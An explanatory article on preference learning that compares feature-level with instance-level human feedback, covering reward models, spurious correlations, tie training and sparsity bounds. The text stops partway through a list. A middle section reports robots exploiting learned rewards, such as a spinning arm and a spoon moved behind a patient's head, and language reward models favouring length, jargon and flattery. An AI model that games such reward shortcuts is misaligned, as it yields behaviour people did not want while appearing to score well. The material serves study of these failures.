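# Feature-level and instance-level human feedback: which generalises better in preference learning?

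## What is the difference between judging an instance and judging a feature?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their judgements. Engineers use it for behaviour they can recognise as good but cannot define with a formula, such as helpful chatbot answers or comfortable driving. Most systems learn from people's choices between two examples. Some researchers also ask people which properties make an example good, hoping the answers will generalise better to cases nobody has judged.

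Instance-level feedback judges particular examples, while feature-level feedback judges a feature, meaning any measurable property that many examples can share. For example, a chef looks at a small, green, spotted mushroom and a large, red, plain one, and picks the green one. That choice is instance-level feedback because it concerns only those two mushrooms. If the chef adds that green mushrooms taste better and that size makes no difference, that remark is feature-level feedback. It covers every green mushroom, including those that neither the chef nor the learning system has seen. Similarly, a chatbot user can prefer one of two answers, or can say that short answers are better than long ones.

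The mushroom example comes from Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), who used foraging in *How to talk so AI will learn* to study how people teach others what is worth having. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) reused the example in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* and added that a chef may want flavour while a collector wants an exotic look. Both might pick A, but for different reasons.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, formally define this distinction as the "content level" of feedback. At the instance level, the target of the feedback consists of whole states or actions, such as the way a household robot has just arranged the pillows. At the feature level, the target is a set of features that generally matches no single state or action. Feedback at either level can be a comparison, as in the feature-level statement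 "In general, I like blue pillows more than green ones". Metz and colleagues also recognise a meta level, for remarks such as an owner's warning that poor eyesight makes small objects hard to tell apart. Such remarks help a designer interpret the owner's other feedback but do not express a preference.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that the level of feedback depends on what the person judges, not on what the machine computes with. Many systems that learn only from choices between instances still use features internally. In robotics, Katz, Maleki and colleagues write in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), designers usually write the features by hand, and users' choices between trajectories (stretches of behaviour) serve only to find how much each feature counts for a given user. The survey also notes that information about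 features can be easier to learn from, but useful features are hard to extract, and people may find an abstract judgement harder than an intuitive choice between two instances.

### How a choice becomes a score

Preference learning usually produces a reward model, a learned function that gives each behaviour a number meant to reflect how much people would prefer it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained such models for simulated robots and Atari games on people's comparisons of pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. People could pick a clip, mark the two as equally good, or mark them as incomparable, which excluded the pair from the training data.

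Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers A to B, and $R$ is the reward. Suppose a reward model gives mushroom A a score of 1 and mushroom B a score of 0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the chef picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Scores of 101 and 100 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters, so the chef's choices can't determine the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

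Training adjusts the reward function until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the chef picks A, the penalty is 0.31; if the chef picks B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other or past each other. (The formula makes a wrong choice between very unequal options almost impossible. People slip more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that any given answer is a coin toss.)

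### The reward as a weighted sum

Features enter when the reward takes the form of a weighted sum:

$$R(a) = \theta_1\varphi_1(a) + \theta_2\varphi_2(a) + \dots + \theta_n\varphi_n(a)$$

Each $\varphi$ is the value of one feature in example $a$, and each $\theta$ is the weight of that feature for the person concerned. Let the chef's weights be +2 for green, −1 for spotted and 0 for large. Mushroom A, green and spotted, then scores 2 − 1 = 1, and mushroom B, which is only large, scores 0. These are the scores behind the 73%. Written with the weights unknown, the difference between the two mushrooms is

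$$R(A) - R(B) = \theta_{\text{green}} + \theta_{\text{spotted}} - \theta_{\text{large}}$$

The chef's choice is evidence that the right-hand side as a whole is above zero, but it doesn't show which of the three weights is responsible. A remark about green mushrooms is evidence about $\theta_{\text{green}}$ alone, and that weight applies to every pair where one mushroom is green and the other is not. This is the formal reason to expect feature-level feedback to generalise better.

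The expectation holds only if the person's preferences divide up like this. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they may not, since somebody may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size as such. A weighted sum can also include features that nobody can name. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) models each user's preferences as a weighted sum of shared features that an algorithm extracts from many people's choices, and some of these features may be unknown even to the user who has the preference. Choices between instances are enough to train such a model, but people can't be asked about its features until somebody has a word for them.

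### What people can convey about a feature

A statement about a feature can provide any of five kinds of information: that the feature matters, which value of it is better, how much weight it should have, how to recognise it, or a general rule that involves it. These concern different parts of the weighted sum of features, and a method designed to use one kind may be unable to use another.

The least a person can convey about a feature is that it matters, meaning that its weight is not zero. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) collected this kind of answer for driving styles in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. Their reward had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance to the centre of the lane. After each choice between two trajectories, they asked which feature was most responsible for it. In their model, the chance of naming a feature rises with its weight multiplied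 by the gap between the two trajectories on that feature, so the answer depends on the pair as well as the person. A passenger who cares a great deal about speed would therefore have no reason to name it if both cars drove equally fast. The answer "speed" alone also does not show whether the passenger wants to go faster or slower.

A designer can ask directly about the direction of a preference. Peng and colleagues used questions such as "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" To use the answers, they added a layer to the weighted sum that gives each feature value its own small reward, then multiplies that reward by the feature's weight. The layer can represent the taste of a cook who prefers medium-sized mushrooms to both small and large ones, which a single positive or negative weight on size could not express.

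Statements about weight carry even more information. In the foraging model of Sumers and colleagues, a teacher can send a message such as ⟨Blue, −2⟩, which names a feature and gives its exact value. There are thirty such messages, because there are six features and five possible values, from −2 to 2. Each message includes both whether the feature matters (whether the value is nonzero) and in which direction (the sign). People seldom give exact values outside a laboratory, but they can often rank features, and the 2023 survey describes systems in which users specify which features are more critical.

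The learner can use any of these statements only if it can already tell green from red. A robot that can't measure its distance to a laptop can't follow the advice to keep away from laptops. Somebody has to supply $\varphi$ itself. One way is through what the survey calls a feature trace, in which a person demonstrates a movement that steadily raises or lowers the feature's value, and the robot learns a measure that rises or falls with it. The trace doesn't show whether the person wants the distance to be large or small. The survey classifies traces as instance-level because the person provides a concrete movement. But a trace teaches the meaning of a feature, and this matters more than its form for what carries over to new cases.

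A general rule goes beyond any one term of the sum. Metz and colleagues give the example of an owner who tells a robot that a certain type of wooden surface always needs a special cleaner. The rule ties a condition to a requirement, and a designer who wanted to fit it into the formula would have to invent a new feature for the combination. With language models, the systems behind chatbots, rules usually enter as written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

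$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt (the user's request), $y$ the response, $c_k$ a criterion and $w_k$ its weight. The score $s$ comes from a judge, often another language model. The shape is that of the weighted sum above, with sentences such as "the reasoning is sound" in the place of measured quantities.

### Reasons and rubrics

Some feedback names a property but is given about a single case. The most common example is a rationale, which is a stated reason for a preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the red one. With the reason added ("because it picks up the large box"), the learner can attribute the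 preference to size rather than colour.

Read strictly, that reason explains only one choice. It does not commit the annotator to preferring large boxes on a crowded shelf, or for some other purpose. Hwang and colleagues build their method on the observation that the same reason, such as "avoids collisions", can recur across many tasks, and they assume it means the same thing each time. This assumption is often sensible, but the designer adds it to what the annotator said, and it turns a remark about one case into feedback about a feature in general.

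Rubrics also fall between judging an instance and judging a feature. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. It separates criteria that hold only within the current task from criteria that rest on principles or professional norms and stay the same across tasks. For example, "gives the maximum daily dose" is useful for judging an answer about paracetamol but not a poem, while "states facts accurately" applies to many more tasks.

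Developers who have a language model write the rubrics make opposite choices about whether the items should be general or specific to a prompt, though they call both kinds rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instructs the model to make every item a "universal principle" and forbids items that mention names, places or other details of the topic, although it allows requirements that come from one particular request, such as a length limit. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs the model to write "prompt-specific" items and rules out generic writing advice.

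Shan and Shao treat the difference as one of degree. They define a constitution as a set of criteria fixed before anyone has seen a prompt, and write it as a probability distribution $P(\mathcal{R})$ over possible rubrics. A rubric for one prompt comes from the conditional distribution $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$, and a rubric for a field such as medicine falls between the two. On this view, constitutions and rubrics are the same kind of object and differ only in how much of the situation is specified. Feedback that names a property can therefore cover one case or many, and calling it a "rubric" or "rationale" tells us only that it names a property.

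### Three meanings of "generalises better"

The boxes also help with the other half of the comparison, since "generalises better" has at least three meanings.

Generalising better can mean that the learner needs fewer judgements to do well in familiar situations, which researchers call sample efficiency. They usually measure it by reward accuracy, which Hwang and colleagues define as the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred behaviour higher. The learner did not train on the held-out pairs, but in this kind of test they come from the same source as the training pairs. If the training pairs all compare large red boxes with small blue ones, so do the held-out pairs.

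Generalising well can mean that the scores stay right when correlations in the data break. Colour in this example is a spurious feature, because it accompanies the preferred box but isn't the reason for the preference. When a large blue box stands next to a small red one, a reward model that relies on colour picks the wrong box. Such a change between training and use is called a distribution shift, and it can arise even when the surroundings stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that people judge responses from one version of a language model, but training against the reward model then produces a new version that responds differently. It calls the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the old responses and on the new ones the "reward-model generalization gap".

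Generalisation can also mean transfer to tasks or people absent from the training data. A reward that captured "avoids collisions" while a robot was pushing cubes might also work when the robot opens drawers. Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user generalisation, which covers new prompts and responses from users who already gave feedback, from inter-user generalisation, which covers users who gave none.

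Success in one of these senses does not establish success in another. A reward model that has learned to prefer red could reach perfect reward accuracy after a few comparisons, and so look extremely efficient, but it would fail on the first large blue box. A model that has correctly learned that the annotator wants large boxes would still work when the colours change, but it would fail for the next user, who has a small shelf. Averages can hide similar failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a model can have high accuracy on held-out pairs and still make systematic errors on some group of prompts or for a minority of raters.

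The same difficulty arises in machine learning outside preference learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and they warn that these models can behave very differently in deployment. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, divides generalisation more finely into six types, including robustness, transfer across tasks and transfer across subject domains. These distinctions matter for reward models because, according to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), one common design generalises worse than another when the wording changes, but as well or better when the subject domain changes.

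## Why can judgements of instances generalise badly?

When two features always occur together in the training pairs, as size and colour do in the box example, a reward based on either feature or any mixture of the two fits the choices equally well.

### One set of choices, many rewards

Take the annotator who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. Let red count as +1 and blue as −1, and let the large box be one unit larger. In every training pair, the preferred box minus the rejected one gives a feature difference of (1, 2), that is, 1 for size and 2 for colour. The difference between the two scores is then

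$$R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected}) = \theta_{\text{size}} + 2\,\theta_{\text{colour}}$$

As with the chef's mushrooms, the choices are evidence about the sum, not about either weight alone. Many pairs of weights give a sum of 5. They disagree when the colours are the other way round and a large blue box stands next to a small red one:

| Weights (size, colour) | Score difference in training | Predicted probability of choosing the large box | Score difference after the colour swap | Predicted probability after the swap |
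|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.993 | 5 | 0.993 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.731 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 0.993 | −3 | 0.047 |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | 0.993 | −5 | 0.007 |

Which of these does training return? The standard method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest. For a pair with feature difference $d$, the step is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(1-p)\,d$$

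where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's actual choice and $\eta$ is a small constant. Every training pair has the same $d$, so every step is a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at zero therefore stay proportional to (1, 2). When they reach (1, 2) itself, the score difference in training is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the predicted probability is 0.993. After the colour swap the feature difference is (1, −2), the score difference is 1 − 4 = −3, and the probability that the annotator picks the large box falls to 0.047. Further training makes this worse. At (2, 4) the model is even surer of the familiar pairs, but the probability for the swapped pair is down to 0.002.

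Colour gets twice the weight of size only because the designer coded red and blue two units apart. If red had been coded as 1 and blue as 0, the weights would have been equal, and the model would have scored both items in the swapped pair equally. The annotator's preferences do not determine which weighting is correct, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not either.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied the general problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward function partially identifiable if several functions would fit even unlimited data equally well. This is often harmless, as when the functions differ only in where they put the zero point of the scale. By their criterion, a source of data is sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give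 the same result for that purpose. The box comparisons are therefore sufficient for choosing between further large red boxes and small blue ones, but not for choosing between a large blue box and a small red one.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion about direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They identify two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. First, preferred answers may have more of it on average, as the preferred boxes have more red. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), training picks up such a difference from the first step. Second, the spurious feature may be correlated with a feature that matters, and so have some of the same predictive power. Both depend on the distribution the pairs come from,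 so collecting more pairs from the same distribution removes neither. The proofs assume a model that combines features as a weighted sum, which only approximates a large neural network.

### Robots that optimised the wrong reward

In the box example, the reward model goes wrong only if somebody shows it an unusual pair. A robot that acts on a learned reward can find unusual cases by itself, because it searches for whatever scores highest. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies how much damage this does in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

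A program, not a human, made the judgements in these experiments. It preferred whichever trajectory scored higher on the task's known "true" reward. The researchers obtained trajectories of varying quality by making a well-trained robot act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They trained each reward model on 52,326 pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from other trajectories. Then they trained a robot by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of reward), once with the learned reward and once with the true one.

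| Task | Reward accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor reinforcement learning can't explain the gap, because the learned rewards were higher for the failing behaviour than for the successful behaviour. In Feeding, they averaged 277 for the failing behaviour and 124 for the successful one.

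The Reacher arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, high-reward states had a slight tendency to involve high speed, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The weight hardly mattered for ordinary trajectories, which varied little in speed, but it could give a spinning arm an enormous score. The feeding robot moved its spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where moving closer to the mouth is the same as moving further in one direction, and the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction. In Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

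Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions, starting with distractor features, such as joint angles, which the true reward ignores. The robot did much better in Reacher without them, and the more of them the reward model could use, the worse the robot performed. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because there the model misused a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Feature-level feedback would not have corrected this error if the person had said only that the spoon's position was important.

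Mistakes in the labels also made the robots' performance collapse, even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. The simulated annotators in this part of the study chose probabilistically, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In one comparison, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training trajectories than one learned from noise-free labels, but further from it on the trajectories the robot later produced.

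The third manipulation hid information from the reward model. In Feeding, when the model could not observe what happened to the food, the robot succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the model had every relevant feature. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents on the way. A robot with the true reward and equally limited observations succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the task was still feasible. In Itch Scratching, by contrast, the reward model had all the measurements it needed to recognise a scratch but did not learn how to combine them. Performance rose sharply once the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for "scratched".

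More data helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from zero to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. The failures are not inevitable, since the larger datasets produced a reward that ranked behaviours more or less correctly in a further task, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Knowing the true reward makes the failures unusually easy to diagnose, but the experiments don't show how often comparisons by real people lead to the same result.

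### Shortcuts in reward models for language

With language models, the best-known shortcut is length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer responses are overrepresented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, so a reward model can use length as a proxy for quality.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions so that, as far as possible, only that feature changed. They compared the choices of four reward models with the majority verdict of three people. Reward models and other language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it in more than half the cases. Across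 the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's.

The training data contained much weaker tendencies. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. But the reward models agreed with people most about lists, disagreeing in only about 15% of cases. People do often like lists, so a preference for formatting isn't necessarily a shortcut.

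Newer reward models can still be swayed by length, and some are now biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including the one that then led a major leaderboard. They gave each model school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordy correct answer averaging 477 words. An older model performed at chance when lengths were similar but favoured the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was wordy. All five also preferred wrong answers stated plainly to the same answers with an admission of doubt.

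Correcting for length on every prompt can fail because length sometimes matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work in which two methods of reducing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared training data with weak (10%) and strong (90%) spurious correlations, and found that models often, but not always, got worse as the correlations strengthened. Methods that learn from preferences held up relatively well on mathematical reasoning.

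*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a broader test of whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to one task, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and four prompts, each tailored to make a different response the right one. For example, the terse, formal response is right for someone who wants a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and the chatty one is right for someone who wants a talk for teenagers. The best of the 24 reward models chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best score for picking the right response out of all four was 49.27%, where guessing would give 25%.

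A reward model that always favoured long or formal answers would do badly on RMGAP, but so would one without that bias that failed to identify which kind of answer the prompt required. The benchmark therefore measures adaptation to diverse preferences, and shortcuts are only one possible cause of failure. Language models wrote the responses and the tailored prompts, so scores might differ on real users' requests. All 24 systems run on open models, and the strongest commercial models may do better.

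### Can better-chosen pairs solve the problem?

The boxes caused trouble because every pair had the same feature difference. A designer can choose other pairs, so the problem doesn't show that comparisons are the wrong kind of feedback. Suppose the annotator sees a red box and a blue box of the same size and calls them equally good. The feature difference is (0, 2). A model with weights (1, 2) gives the red box a 98% chance of being picked, so the tie incurs a large penalty, which training reduces by shrinking the colour weight. If training continues on both kinds of pair, the colour weight goes to zero and the model relies on size alone.

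A pair with the colours swapped also works. Suppose the annotator picks a large blue box over a small red one. The model with weights (1, 2) gives that choice a probability of only 0.047, so by the formula for the gradient step, this one pair lowers the colour weight about as much as 142 ordinary pairs raise it. A few well-chosen instances can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, without anyone giving feedback on colour itself.

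In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested ties on a small language model. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with quality in the training data and negatively in the test data. The researchers made ties by copying the winning hotel and replacing those seven details with another hotel's. In the other task, the safe answer was always better. It usually contained more emojis than the other answer in training, but fewer in the test. For this task, they made ties by deleting the emojis from the safe answer.

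Ties differ in how much they teach. If the model already gives both responses the same score, training on the tie changes nothing, so the researchers picked the ties on which the scores differed most. With 500 ties, this rule gave 92.1% accuracy on the reversed hotel test, against 74.6% for ties picked at random. On the emoji test the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. (Random here means a random choice from a pool of ties that the researchers had already constructed. It does not mean more ordinary comparisons.)

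How the pairs are constructed also matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given bias, added the bias to the rejected answer, and continued training reward models on the modified pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had not been overrating those features. When the biased answer always loses, a model learns to penalise the feature rather than to be indifferent to it, as it would from ties.

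### What the designer has to know

To build such pairs, a designer must suspect that colour influences the model and be able to change the colour while keeping everything else the same. This is easy with boxes but harder with text, because a rewrite that adds jargon may also change the length or the meaning. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this by having the language model rewrite each altered answer to reverse the change, so that both members of a pair had been through the same process and any side effects would tend to cancel.

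The designer must also know which member of the pair is better, or that neither is. The hotel and emoji ties relied on the researchers' knowledge that certain details didn't affect quality. That is effectively a feature-level judgement, even though the learner receives it as examples. If a person tells the learner which features are irrelevant, it can also make such pairs itself by swapping those features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead changes one attribute that matters and leaves the spurious ones alone, which requires a list of what matters.

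But the designer can show people two boxes that differ only in colour and let them decide whether they care. The designer then needs a list of features to vary, but doesn't have to decide which ones matter. This is probably the strongest version of the case for instance-level feedback, and the work required depends on the length of the list.

People's judgements of the pairs also limit how good a model trained on them can become. A commenter on the LessWrong post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* described a designer who can't observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful inspection. According to the reply, ties can't take a model beyond that careful judgement, but they can reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance.

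Software can suggest some shortcuts that people haven't thought to look for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's scores. It checked each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six likely shortcuts in one reward model, including padding, overconfident wording and repetition of the user's own details. The method still required a judgement about which proposed behaviours were unrelated to quality, and another language model helped to make it.

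They then put the shortcuts into rejected answers and trained the reward model on the resulting pairs. Its score on a benchmark of reward-model exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of untargeted, general preference data raised it to 76.2%. This is most of the gain and more than the theory would suggest, perhaps because the general data came from a different source than the model's original training set. Targeting made a much bigger difference on a second benchmark, which tests for biases in judging. The targeted pairs raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5%, while general data raised it only to 70.1%.

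Active learning, in which an algorithm selects the comparisons it predicts will be most informative, might find the decisive pairs without a designer. It ought to work well for the boxes. A reward based on size and a reward based on colour make opposite predictions about a large blue box and a small red one, so a learner that had ruled out neither reward would select that pair. However, the pair must be available, and the learner must not have settled on colour already.

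The evidence so far is less encouraging than the argument. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six small grid-world tasks with misleading correlations. In several, the agent carries a glass of water that stops rippling when the agent stands still, so calm water is correlated with having reached the goal. Two established active selection methods often did no better than ordinary preference learning. In the simplest task, the average return was 12.9 with ordinary learning, 7.3 with selection by information gain, 14.7 with the other established method and 18.1 with the researchers' own algorithm. Their algorithm sorts trajectories into a complete ranking, so that each new answer implies many further comparisons, and it had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. The researchers describe the statistical support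 as not particularly strong, with only five runs per task.

Tien and colleagues also collected new preferences during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest version of the robot, compared them with each other and with the old data, and continued training. The simulated annotator was therefore judging the robot's own mistakes, which should have exposed the faulty reward. The reward model then predicted preferences very accurately, but the robot still performed badly.

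## How much can a feature answer save in theory?

A choice between two boxes conveys at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary statistical problems, where every observation is a measured quantity. When Basu and colleagues asked which of seven driving features was most responsible for a choice, the answer could convey up to $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits.

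Both figures are maxima, because an answer conveys less if the learner could have predicted it. The model with weights (1, 2) for size and colour gives the large red box a 99.3% chance of being chosen, so one more choice of that kind conveys about 0.06 bits. Feature answers can also be predictable. If nine in ten passengers named speed and the rest split evenly among the other six features, an answer would convey about 0.73 bits on average, less than a well-balanced comparison.

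### Three features out of a hundred

The gap widens when there are many features and only a few matter. Suppose a learner can measure 100 features, of which exactly three have a nonzero weight. The number of possible sets of three is

$$\binom{100}{3} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98}{6} = 161{,}700$$

Seventeen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^{17}$ = 131,072 possibilities, which is too few, so the learner needs at least 18. If it also has to find out whether the person wants more or less of each feature, there are eight times as many possibilities, and the minimum rises to 21. A person who knows the three features can supply the same 17.3 bits in one sentence by listing them.

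Eighteen is an optimistic figure because it assumes that each question splits the remaining possibilities almost in half and that the person never answers wrongly. If each answer had a 73% chance of being right, it would convey at most 0.16 bits, and the learner would need roughly 108 answers to identify the three features reliably. Those answers would still not show how much each feature counts.

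### What the learner gains from knowing which features matter

Let $d$ be the number of features, $k$ the number that matter and $n$ the number of comparisons. Yao and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the predicted score differences, over the pairs that people compared. If every feature might matter, the best possible method has a worst-case error proportional to $d/n$, a rate known from earlier work. If at most $k$ features matter, but the learner doesn't know which, they prove that the rate falls to

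$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}$$

When only three of 100 features matter, the error falls from 100/$n$ to about 10.5/$n$, ignoring constant factors. If the learner also knows which three matter, it faces an ordinary three-feature problem, with error proportional to 3/$n$.

*Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak, 2019) obtained similar results for a system that recommends articles. The system shows a reader one article at a time, and the reader rates it and can highlight words that influenced the rating. The paper measures regret, the total reward the system loses over $T$ rounds by not always showing the best article. Without highlights, regret grows like $d\sqrt{T}$, or like $\sqrt{dk}\,\sqrt{T}$ for methods that take advantage of few words mattering. With highlights, it grows like $k\sqrt{T}$.

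| 100 features, 3 that matter | Learner assumes nothing | Learner knows that few matter | Learner knows which three matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error after $n$ comparisons | 100/$n$ | 10.5/$n$ | 3/$n$ |
| Regret after $T$ recommendations | 100√$T$ | 17√$T$ | 3√$T$ |

For comparisons, most of the saving comes from assuming that few features matter, which a designer can do without asking anyone. Naming the features that matter reduces the error by a further factor of $\log(100/3)$, or about 3.5. This factor grows slowly with the total number of features, and would be about 12.7 if three out of a million mattered.

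A learner can't always get the full saving that sparsity offers, because the method with the best rate has to fit a model for every possible set of features. Choosing three features out of 100 means fitting 161,700 models, and choosing ten out of 1,000 means fitting about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$. The practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. It does nearly as well as the exhaustive search if the features that matter aren't too correlated with the others in the training pairs. Otherwise, the guaranteed bound on its error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

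Yao and colleagues tried this penalty on language reward models. Test accuracy rose by 0.9% when they trained the whole model and by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer. In the larger model, that layer combined 2,048 internal features. These features have no names, so an annotator could not have picked out the useful ones.

People will also sometimes name the wrong features. In the analysis by Oswal and colleagues, marking an irrelevant word adds about as much regret as having one more relevant word to learn. A reader who marked three irrelevant words as well as the three relevant ones would double the regret from 3√$T$ to 6√$T$, which is still far below 100√$T$. Omitting a relevant word is potentially worse, because the system gives no weight to unmarked words. The system therefore keeps showing some articles at random, though less and less often, to give the reader more chances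 to mark missing words.

### Shrinking the set of candidate functions

A learner picks one function from a set of candidates, and a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong function that fits the training data by luck. Naming the relevant features shrinks the set. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, analysed this for classifiers that use a weighted sum of features, such as one that separates politics articles from sport articles. Training normally penalises large weights equally on all features, but their method divides the penalty by a factor $c$ for features the annotator marked as relevant. Unmarked features stay in the model, so one the annotator forgot can still gain weight if the data support it strongly enough.

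Their theorem limits how much worse the classifier can do on new cases than on its training cases. The limit depends on the following quantity, taken at its largest over all cases:

$$\lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{\lVert x_R \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{c}\lVert x_o \rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $w^*$ is the ideal set of weights, $x_R$ a case's relevant features, and $x_o$ its other features. If there are 100 features, each equal to +1 or −1, and three are relevant, the expression under the first root is 3 + 97 = 100 when $c$ = 1. With $c$ = 10 it drops to 3 + 9.7 = 12.7, and the classifier can reach the same limit with about an eighth of the examples. This saving applies to the guaranteed limit on error, and actual errors may fall by more or less.

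Feature answers can also save computation. Poulis and Dasgupta describe documents that each mix several topics, some of which indicate a label. Even finding a way to assign labels to topics that fits the labelled documents is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. If annotators also highlight predictive words, the learner only has to count how often each topic's words accompany each label.

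### Correcting a learner one mistake at a time

In all these methods somebody has to say which features matter for the task as a whole. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, ask for something easier, a feature that separates two particular cases. Their example is a program that learns to classify animals:

1. A new animal arrives, such as a seahorse.
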